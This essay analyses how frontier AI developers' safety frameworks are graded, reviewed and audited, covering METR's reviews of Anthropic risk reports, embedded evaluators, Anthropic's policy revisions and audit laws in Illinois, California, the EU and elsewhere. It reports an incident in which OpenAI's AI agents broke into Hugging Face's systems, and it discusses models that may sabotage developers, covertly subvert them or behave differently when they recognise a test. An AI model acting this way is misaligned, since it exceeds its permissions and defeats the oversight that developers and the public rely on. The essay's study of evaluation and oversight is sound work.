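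*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) is much more detailed. It scores twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. For each score it gives supporting quotations, reasoning and suggestions for improvement, so a developer can see why it lost points.

The 65 criteria adapt risk management practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. These industries are a sensible benchmark, because the public may well expect AI companies to provide as much assurance as other high-risk industries. But the criteria assess how a company manages risk, and include no equivalent of the SBTi's 4.2% a year, which connects one company's target to a physical limit. A framework could do well on all of them and still set a threshold too high, if nobody knows at what level of capability the danger starts.

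The most prominent grades come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Its expert reviewers assess companies on 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives these grades:

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
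| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The grade is coarse because only four indicators concern the frameworks. A B- also doesn't mean that a framework would prevent a catastrophe. No company in the same index scored above D+ for "existential safety".

All of these graders assess published frameworks, which state a developer's promises but contain very little about whether it keeps them. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that some of its safety tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as prompting it to reason step by step. A model tested without them may seem less capable than it is. No one could have discovered this omission by reading Anthropic's policy. A developer can also raise its score by improving the document without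 changing its practices.

Developers can answer the graders through a survey. In its reply for the 2025 index, published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it gave early versions of its o3 model to outside testers, including the US and UK government institutes and independent laboratories. The reply is useful because it covers work the framework alone wouldn't reveal. But the graders have to take most of it on trust, and it concerns how OpenAI tests its models, not whether its thresholds are low enough.

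### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A reviewer needs access to the company to check claims about its actual models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has had more access at Anthropic than most reviewers. It reviews Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its current models is low.

The first was a pilot in October 2025, in which METR (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by two Claude models was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic gave METR its drafts both with and without redactions, so METR could judge what the public version left out. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

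METR (2026) next reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one from February 11 and one it received on March 3. It published an opinion on each, with an appendix on the differences. In the second opinion, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would help in places. Publishing both opinions is more open than ISO 14064-3 requires of a verifier, who doesn't have to mention errors the client corrects in time.

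The May 2026 review was more critical. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, that there was very little risk of the models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument covered only full automation, although AI could speed up research dangerously before it could do all of it.

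METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

These reviews test accuracy in a slightly wider sense than an emissions check does, because a statement that risk is very low depends on judgement and forecasts as well as records. Part of the work therefore resembles ISO validation. Measurement can also be less reliable, because an AI model, unlike a boiler, may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

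The terms have varied a lot, even for one report. Two METR reviews cover different chapters of the August report:

- The October review covered misalignment, meaning the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though in the end it made no redactions.
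- The November review covered automated research. METR spent eleven weeks on it and saw internal test scores, data on training and interviews with staff.

Both count as an outside review by METR, but the second tested Anthropic's claims much harder.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets rules for external review, covering how reviewers are chosen, when they review, what they can access, and what a review should contain. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission, has been able to request a review, and Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. This is a modest protection against managers choosing lenient reviewers, although the Trust is part of Anthropic's governance. The AI blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust hadn't requested a review of the August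 report.

### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the two-years-in-one threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models covered (those up to July 15) was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

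The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The best estimate is 5% below the threshold of 2, and the interval extends well to either side of it. The figures also include models finished after July, which makes them less conclusive for the models in the risk report.

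The choice of comparison period adds to the uncertainty. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's definition uses 2018 to 2024. If progress was already faster in METR's comparison period than in Anthropic's, the speed-up by Anthropic's definition is greater than 1.9. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, concluded from the report and the policy that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

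Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends even more on how the threshold is defined. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, the threshold could mean either a doubling of progress in AI capabilities or a doubling of researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in capabilities. In METR's informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Such self-reports are unreliable, as METR had pointed out in May, but these would have to be six times too high for the true figure to be 2. If the threshold were a doubling of productivity, there would be little argument that Anthropic had crossed it.

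The dispute over accuracy is also about whether Anthropic adhered to its framework. If the models had crossed the threshold by July, its safeguards against theft and its internal monitoring should already have been in place. An emissions assurer can tolerate a 5% error in the total, but here an error of that size could determine whether Anthropic was required to have those safeguards.

Readers can't examine much of the evidence. The non-profit METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern for a report on how AI speeds up research. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions and to list the important evidence that it could and couldn't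 discuss.

Readers of an accountant's report don't see the evidence either, but they know which standard the accountant followed and that a regulator can inspect the work. Readers of METR's reviews mostly have to rely on METR's reputation.

### What happened to the embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to hosting independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to his. The pledges followed a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later in September, both companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment.

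Anthropic's first named partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and already had a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture seems to be a clear example of what they opposed.

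Anthropic's arrangement with METR is stronger. Six METR employees have had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems since October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed.

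Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The team can't share its work even with METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

The November review of automated research had a broader restriction, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The new terms may not have applied to work begun earlier. The next METR report should show whether "narrowly defined" redactions leave readers more of the evidence.

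Most outside evaluators will get less access than METR. Anthropic is setting up three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest one investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report under these lowest-tier terms.

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16, with four assessors. The main terms, as thezvi sets them out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are these:

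| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a second, broader assessment not yet settled |
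| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

The assessors are serious organizations that ask useful questions, but they clearly have less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. At Anthropic, METR used Slack to poll staff.

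Apollo can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.) Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Korbak may have a grievance, but he had also been OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships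 with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

Even with access, reviewers may have more material than they can analyze themselves. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

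None of the four assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out, and this is the most important gap. Apollo, for example, will examine four claims, including that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers. Checking the accuracy of those claims is valuable, but if OpenAI promised a certain safeguard before release and then skipped it, no assessor would be assigned to find out. METR's terms at Anthropic do allow findings on the company's practices, so METR could report a broken commitment there.

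### Two proposals for more systematic checks

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., May 2025) proposes that an independent party assess whether a developer complies with its safety framework. Anthropic and the Emirati technology company G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews. The paper covers practical questions such as who could conduct the reviews, what information reviewers could use, what they could publish, and how a finding of noncompliance could affect decisions about developing and releasing models.

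Most voluntary reviews leave that last question open. METR (2026), for instance, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and stated in September that the tests were "not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Verifying such claims would be the main task of a compliance review, which could have consequences if the developer agreed in advance to delay a release after a bad result.

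However, the reviewer couldn't call the framework inadequate. Homewood and colleagues separate compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether a framework and the way a company implements it are enough for the risks. If a framework promises safety tests every six months, a compliance reviewer can establish whether the company ran them on time, but judging whether six months is too long would take an adequacy review.

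*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader audits, in which independent auditors with deep, secure and timely access assess safety and security practices across a whole company and continue to do so as risks change. It also discusses the dangers of letting companies pay their own auditors, and proposes "AI Assurance Levels" to rank audits by how thorough they are.

Standard labels for levels of assurance would improve these reviews by showing how thorough each one was, as "limited" and "reasonable" do for emissions. At present, a reader has to study the notes on access to learn that reviewers read one chapter of Anthropic's August report and spent eleven weeks investigating another.

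But an auditor could be almost certain that a company kept to its six-month interval and still have no view on whether the interval was safe. The auditor could call a framework inadequate only if the audit criteria included a minimum standard for frameworks, which someone would have to write and defend. A company-wide audit of practices leaves more room for such a standard than a compliance review does, because the auditor can compare the practices with something other than the company's own promises.

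Some claims may also be impossible to assure at the highest levels. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the settings of the test. Accountants decline to assure emissions figures that are too uncertain, and an AI auditor may have to do the same with a claim that a model would never sabotage its developer.

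### How a company can keep a weaker promise

A review of adherence has another weakness, which no amount of access can fix, because the company can change the text.

In 2024, for example, Anthropic responded to a small lapse partly by relaxing the requirement it had missed. Its first policy required safety tests every three months, and the company found that it had finished one round three days late. Its next policy extended the interval to six months, so the same round would pass a review against the new policy with almost three months to spare. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself and explained that a longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. That is a decent reason, and the three-day delay probably made no difference to anyone's safety.

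The change in February 2026 was much larger. Anthropic had described its previous policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic no longer promises to pause in those circumstances if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. In exchange, it promised to publish risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with detailed safety goals.

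Suppose Anthropic trains a model that could cause a catastrophe, and the safeguards that would make the risk acceptable need three more months. A competitor has a model that is about as capable. Anthropic releases its own model anyway, and publishes an honest risk report and an updated roadmap. An adherence reviewer would reach these results:

| Question | Under Version 2.2 | Under Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
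| Did Anthropic hold back the model until the safeguards were ready? | No, so it broke its commitment | No, but the policy didn't require it to |
| Did it publish a risk report and a roadmap? | Not part of the policy | Yes |
| Result | Fail | Pass |

The model, the missing safeguards and the danger to the public are the same in both columns. A reviewer under Version 3.0 would be right to issue a pass, and the risk report might be accurate. Version 3.0 made it easier for Anthropic to comply while taking a risk that its old policy ruled out.

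Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, makes most of the company's case for the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that the old policy had always allowed revisions and specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for this. He also thought that some of the old requirements were distorting its safety work. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this doesn't give reviewers a commitment they can check.

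GovAI broadly agrees that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. This argument is partly persuasive. If Anthropic was never going to stop while its competitors continued, the old text was falsely reassuring, and a pause by one company might have done little for safety. The new risk reports also gave METR something to examine. But GovAI notes that the new documents still rely largely on self-reporting, and worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

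A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the earlier policy an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions.

A reviewer could expose such a change by comparing the new text with the old and listing each commitment that had become weaker. Anthropic's website offers marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It lists none for Version 3.0, the largest revision, presumably because the company rewrote the whole document.

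Public graders are well placed to make this comparison because they need only the published texts. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments, as Axios reports in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to B-. The new roadmap and risk reports may have raised the grade more than the lost pledge lowered it, but readers can't see both changes in a single letter grade.

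## Audits of AI safety frameworks in law

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Like Illinois, California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but neither requires them to hire an auditor. The EU relies on developers to assess their own frameworks, though a regulator can intervene.

### Who needs an audit in Illinois

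The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, became law on July 6, 2026. Its audit rule applies to "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the state's House 110–0, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

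From January 1, 2028, each of these developers must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects chosen by the legislature, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using its models internally. Each developer decides what to promise about these subjects.

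Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue promises to test its models every six months for their ability to help someone make a biological weapon. It also promises that if a model crosses a threshold the developer has chosen, it will hold the model back until certain safeguards are ready. The law sets neither the interval nor the threshold, so the developer could have promised a test every 12 months and chosen a higher threshold.

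### What the auditor has to determine

The auditor's report must describe "whether the large frontier developer has substantially complied with the requirements of this Section". One of those requirements is to comply with the framework, so the auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed it. The auditor would look for evidence that the developer ran its tests every six months and held back any model that crossed the threshold.

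The law doesn't define "substantially". If the developer ran one round of tests three days late, as Anthropic once did under its own policy, most auditors would presumably still find substantial compliance. Auditors could reasonably disagree about a round that was two months late. The report must also describe any "material deviations" and the reasons for them, so a reader may learn about the delay even if the auditor finds substantial compliance.

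The audit also covers accuracy to some extent. The same section of the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and the developer's compliance with its framework. If the developer announced that a model had stayed below its threshold while its test records showed the opposite, the auditor should report this. But the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. This would probably protect a statement like Anthropic's in August that its models hadn't reached its threshold for faster AI progress, even if METR's doubts about it prove correct.

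The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is adequate. For example, an auditor who thinks six months between tests is far too long has no duty to mention it. The report can include recommendations, but the law describes these as ways to improve how the developer ensures compliance.

The audit also leaves out some of the law's other duties, because they are in different sections. For example, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours and must not punish employees who report dangers. The auditor will see how the framework deals with incidents but doesn't have to check whether the developer met the 72-hour deadline. This seems to be an oversight, because another part of SB 315 lets developers follow a federal law instead of the Illinois rules only if the federal law requires audits that include incident reporting.

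### How thorough the audit will be

SB 315 doesn't specify whether audits must provide limited or reasonable assurance. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which would be clear for financial accounts, but an auditor of a safety framework has to adapt standards that accountants wrote for other subjects. Two auditors could both report substantial compliance, one after interviewing staff and finding nothing to suggest a breach, and the other after tracing every test result back to the original logs.

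Some requirements suggest a thorough audit. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. By contrast, accountants giving limited assurance on emissions don't have to test controls. The auditor must also describe the methods and information they used, which should help readers compare audits.

The law also gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published. The developer can impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to work on its premises and restricting copying or even note-taking. These rules make sense for documents that could help someone steal a model, but an auditor who can't take notes may lack the records to defend a critical finding that the developer disputes.

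Under SB 315, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. These protections are useful, but the bill doesn't specifically address consulting work or joint business, such as Accenture's business group with Anthropic. It also doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

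Under SB 315, the duties to comply with a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on January 1, 2028, so an audit early that year could cover only a few weeks of compliance. Lawmakers originally planned a 2027 start. SB 315 sets no deadline for the auditor's report, so the first informative reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

### What happens after a bad audit

The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can make the redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain them as far as it safely can.

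The Illinois law only requires the developer to send a redacted copy of its reports to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and the access they can request is also subject to redactions. The attorney general may therefore have to decide whether to sue without seeing the most important evidence. Another clause exempts any unredacted report the state obtains from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected that officials would sometimes get one. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes both offices as receiving the full reports, which the law does not require.

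A negative audit finding carries no penalty of its own, but a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same maximums apply to skipping the audit or making a false statement, and only the attorney general can sue.

For the fictional developer, $1 million is 0.05% of a year's revenue. If the safeguards it promised would delay a model by three months, it might lose far more by keeping its promise than by breaking it and paying the $1 million. The bad publicity could still matter to its customers, and penalties for repeated violations would add up.

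The developer also has an easier way to avoid a penalty. It can replace a promise to test "every six months" with a promise to test "at appropriate intervals", which an auditor could hardly ever find it had broken. SB 315 requires the developer to publish a material change within 30 days and justify it. If this rule had been in force in February 2026, Anthropic would have had to justify dropping its unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic published its reasons anyway, and SB 315 has no test of whether such reasons are good.

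### How California dropped its audits

California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. When the governor signed the law in September 2025, the California Governor's Office (2025) listed a civil penalty for violations and yearly recommendations for updating the law, but no audits.

An earlier version would have required an independent auditor to assess each year whether the developer had complied with its own safety protocol, and the attorney general would have received the results. This history comes from *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Lawmakers also removed audit requirements from bills on companion chatbots and on bias in health care.

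In its analysis, the committee inferred a reason for the change to SB 53 from a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups opposed a different bill. The groups described the supply of AI auditors as "virtually non-existent" and wanted certified professionals who follow clear standards and face consequences for misconduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and how.

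The shortage of AI auditors is a real problem, but few firms will train them until somebody has to hire them. A state that waits for a mature profession could therefore wait a long time. Trade groups whose members would have to pay for the audits also have a reason to emphasize the shortage.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses much the same template as California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Like California's law, it doesn't require annual audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. In SBTi terms, developers in California and New York are like a small Category B company, which reports its own progress with no outside check of the figures.

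### Rules for auditors that nobody has to hire

In September 2026, California's governor signed two more laws on the subject on the same day, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire a verification organization or an auditor.

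As late as July, SB 813 would have gone much further on adequacy. A new state commission would have written voluntary "advanced safety standards" with criteria for judging whether a system's safeguards were adequate and whether its remaining risk was appropriate. A developer could have asked a designated organization to assess its system against this public benchmark, roughly as a company asks SBTi Services to assess its target.

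The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no commission and no advanced standards. By January 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating the organizations, and each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. An organization might therefore judge adequacy, but it would use rules it wrote itself. Similarly, ISO/IEC 17029 lets a checking firm own the programme it applies.

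The published record doesn't explain the change, but opponents had criticized this part of the bill. The Chamber of Commerce argued that seven commissioners couldn't have enough expertise to oversee standards in fields as different as health care and transport. TechNet, another trade group, warned that several states could adopt incompatible definitions of best practice. The first objection seems weaker, because the commission would have consulted working groups, and the SBTi's small staff also writes rules for many industries. The second is more serious for a developer that sells the same model everywhere.

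*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. The framework is new, but its effect depends on whether developers volunteer.

AB 1405 may have more practical effect. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A developer that voluntarily paid for an audit of its SB 53 compliance would probably need a registered auditor.

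The independence rules are more specific than those in Illinois:

- Auditors can't examine systems they helped to design or operate.
- They can't assign someone to an audit who had a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months.
- The individuals doing the audit can't seek a job with the client while it is under way. (An earlier draft would have banned them from taking one for 12 months afterwards.)

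The audit report must describe whether the client followed its internal safety standards, within the audit's scope, and disclose gaps in the evidence or the auditor's access. This disclosure would have been useful in several of the voluntary reviews. But the report goes to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

Illinois requires audits but has no registry of auditors. California will have a registry, but it does not have to open until a year after the Illinois audits start, and California does not require audits.

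### A federal draft and the White House accord

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Twice a year, large developers would have to hire an organization licensed by a federal centre. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the organization would verify the developer's compliance with the law and assess whether its framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards are adequate.

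The federal centre would set standards of practice for these organizations, receive their results and refer matters to the attorney general. It could also suspend or revoke their licences, which would give auditors a reason to be careful. This is the clearest attempt in the US to combine the two checks. Whether it would work depends on what "adequacy" means. The centre would also develop voluntary standards for evaluating AI systems, which could become the missing criteria. If those standards included little about acceptable risk, each organization would have to decide for itself.

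The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that regulate AI models (ABA Banking Journal, *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI*, 2026). This would probably include the Illinois audit requirement, so if the federal law passed in a weaker form, developers could face less checking than they do now. In July, House members introduced a separate bill that took its proposals for audits and transparency reports from the draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

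The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for an external auditor, but it is voluntary, and a company that signed it and then ignored a bad audit would face no legal penalty under the accord. Outsiders also can't judge how much the audit is worth until they know its terms. If the company wrote the criteria, limited the auditor's access and kept the report private, they couldn't tell whether the audit was very thorough or nearly worthless.

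### Where the EU puts the question of adequacy

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models. A developer that signs the chapter must write a framework and assess it at least once a year.

The framework assessment separates adequacy from adherence. For adequacy, the developer asks whether its processes and safeguards are appropriate for the risks of its models, including any changes it expects over the next 12 months. For adherence, it reports any cases in which it didn't follow the framework, why they happened, and how it will prevent more of them. The fictional developer would have to ask both whether testing every six months is still enough and whether it ran the tests on time.

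The Code therefore covers the right questions, but the developer answers them itself. The chapter calls for independent external evaluators in many cases, but their task is to test models. An evaluator might find that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon but not examine whether the developer's threshold for acting on that result is too high.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can provide an outside judgement of whether a developer's safety framework is adequate. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.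 The maximum fine for a developer with $2 billion in revenue would be $60 million, which is 60 times the highest penalty in Illinois for a first violation.

The AI Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, whatever they have promised. The AI Office could therefore conclude that a developer had broken the law because its framework was too weak, even if the developer had followed it fully. The Illinois attorney general has no comparable power. But the AI Office doesn't have to review each framework and give it a pass or fail, so a framework that has drawn no objection isn't equivalent to a validated climate target, because the office may have barely examined it. The office has had enforcement powers for only a few months, which has given it little time to show how strict it will be.

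### Is this assurance without target validation?

It is tempting to conclude that audits of AI frameworks supply the equivalent of assurance but not of target validation. For Illinois this is mostly right:

| Instrument | Who checks adherence? | Who judges adequacy? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires, every year | Nobody |
| California, SB 53, and New York, RAISE Act | Nobody routinely, though the state can sue | Nobody |
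| California, SB 813 | A designated organization, if the developer asks | The same organization, by its own methods |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | A licensed organization, twice a year | The same organization |
| EU Code and AI Act | The developer, though the AI Office can investigate | The developer, though the AI Office can investigate |
| White House accord | An external auditor, if the terms cover it | Unclear |

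One good objection to this conclusion is that the law sets minimum contents for a framework. A developer in Illinois can't publish one that ignores cybersecurity or the internal use of its models, and an auditor should report the omission. But this only checks completeness, like the SBTi's new check that a transition plan contains the required elements, which a bad plan can pass.

The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk sets a different kind of minimum. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A threshold unrelated to such harm would arguably not meet the law's requirements, so the auditor can compare the framework with the definition.

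But the definition sets only the size of the harm, and the developer decides how likely the harm can be before it acts. Suppose one developer accepts a 1% chance of such an incident each year, and another accepts 0.01%:

chance of at least one incident in ten years = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)¹⁰

The result is about 9.6% for the first developer and 0.1% for the second. Both developers could describe how they set their thresholds, follow their frameworks exactly and pass the audit. SB 315 has no benchmark comparable to the SBTi's 4.2% a year that would distinguish between them. In practice nobody can measure these chances well, so most frameworks wouldn't even state them.

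The ban on false statements can also make adequacy part of an audit, as it does in the EU's climate reporting when a company wrongly claims that its target is compatible with 1.5°C. If a developer claims that its safeguards keep catastrophic risk very low, the auditor may have to consider whether this is materially misleading. The developer can avoid this scrutiny by claiming less, and the ban exempts honest mistakes that were reasonable.

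The conclusion also overstates the assurance that audits of AI safety frameworks can provide. An emissions assurer has the GHG Protocol's accounting rules, a unit of measurement, an assurance standard with two defined levels and, for ISO verifiers, an accreditation system. An Illinois auditor reviewing a safety framework in 2028 may have no equivalent of any of these. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which suggests that California's lawmakers weren't sure there would be any.

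People involved in the Illinois bill disagree about whether enough qualified auditors exist. Daniel Didech, who sponsored it in the House, told lawmakers that a "developing robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms already existed and that the large accounting firms could also do the work. The California trade groups take the opposite view. Both may be partly right, since accounting firms know how to check whether a client followed a written procedure, but few firms can tell whether a test for biological weapons knowledge was any good. There could well be enough auditors for pure adherence audits of a small number of developers.

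The cost objection is weaker because a startup with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't need an audit. Jeremy Kudon, who heads a coalition of startups, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026).

### Should auditors judge adequacy?

The strongest reason to let auditors judge adequacy is that they will see information nobody else outside the company sees. Public graders can criticize a published threshold, but they don't know how close the developer's latest model is to it or what its staff think of the safeguards. An Illinois auditor may know both. It seems wasteful, and possibly dangerous, to give auditors that access and then have them check only whether the developer kept to its schedule.

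An adherence audit on its own rewards low promises, as emissions assurance does. If one developer promises monthly tests and misses two in a year, while another promises one test a year and runs it, the second gets the better report despite testing a tenth as often.

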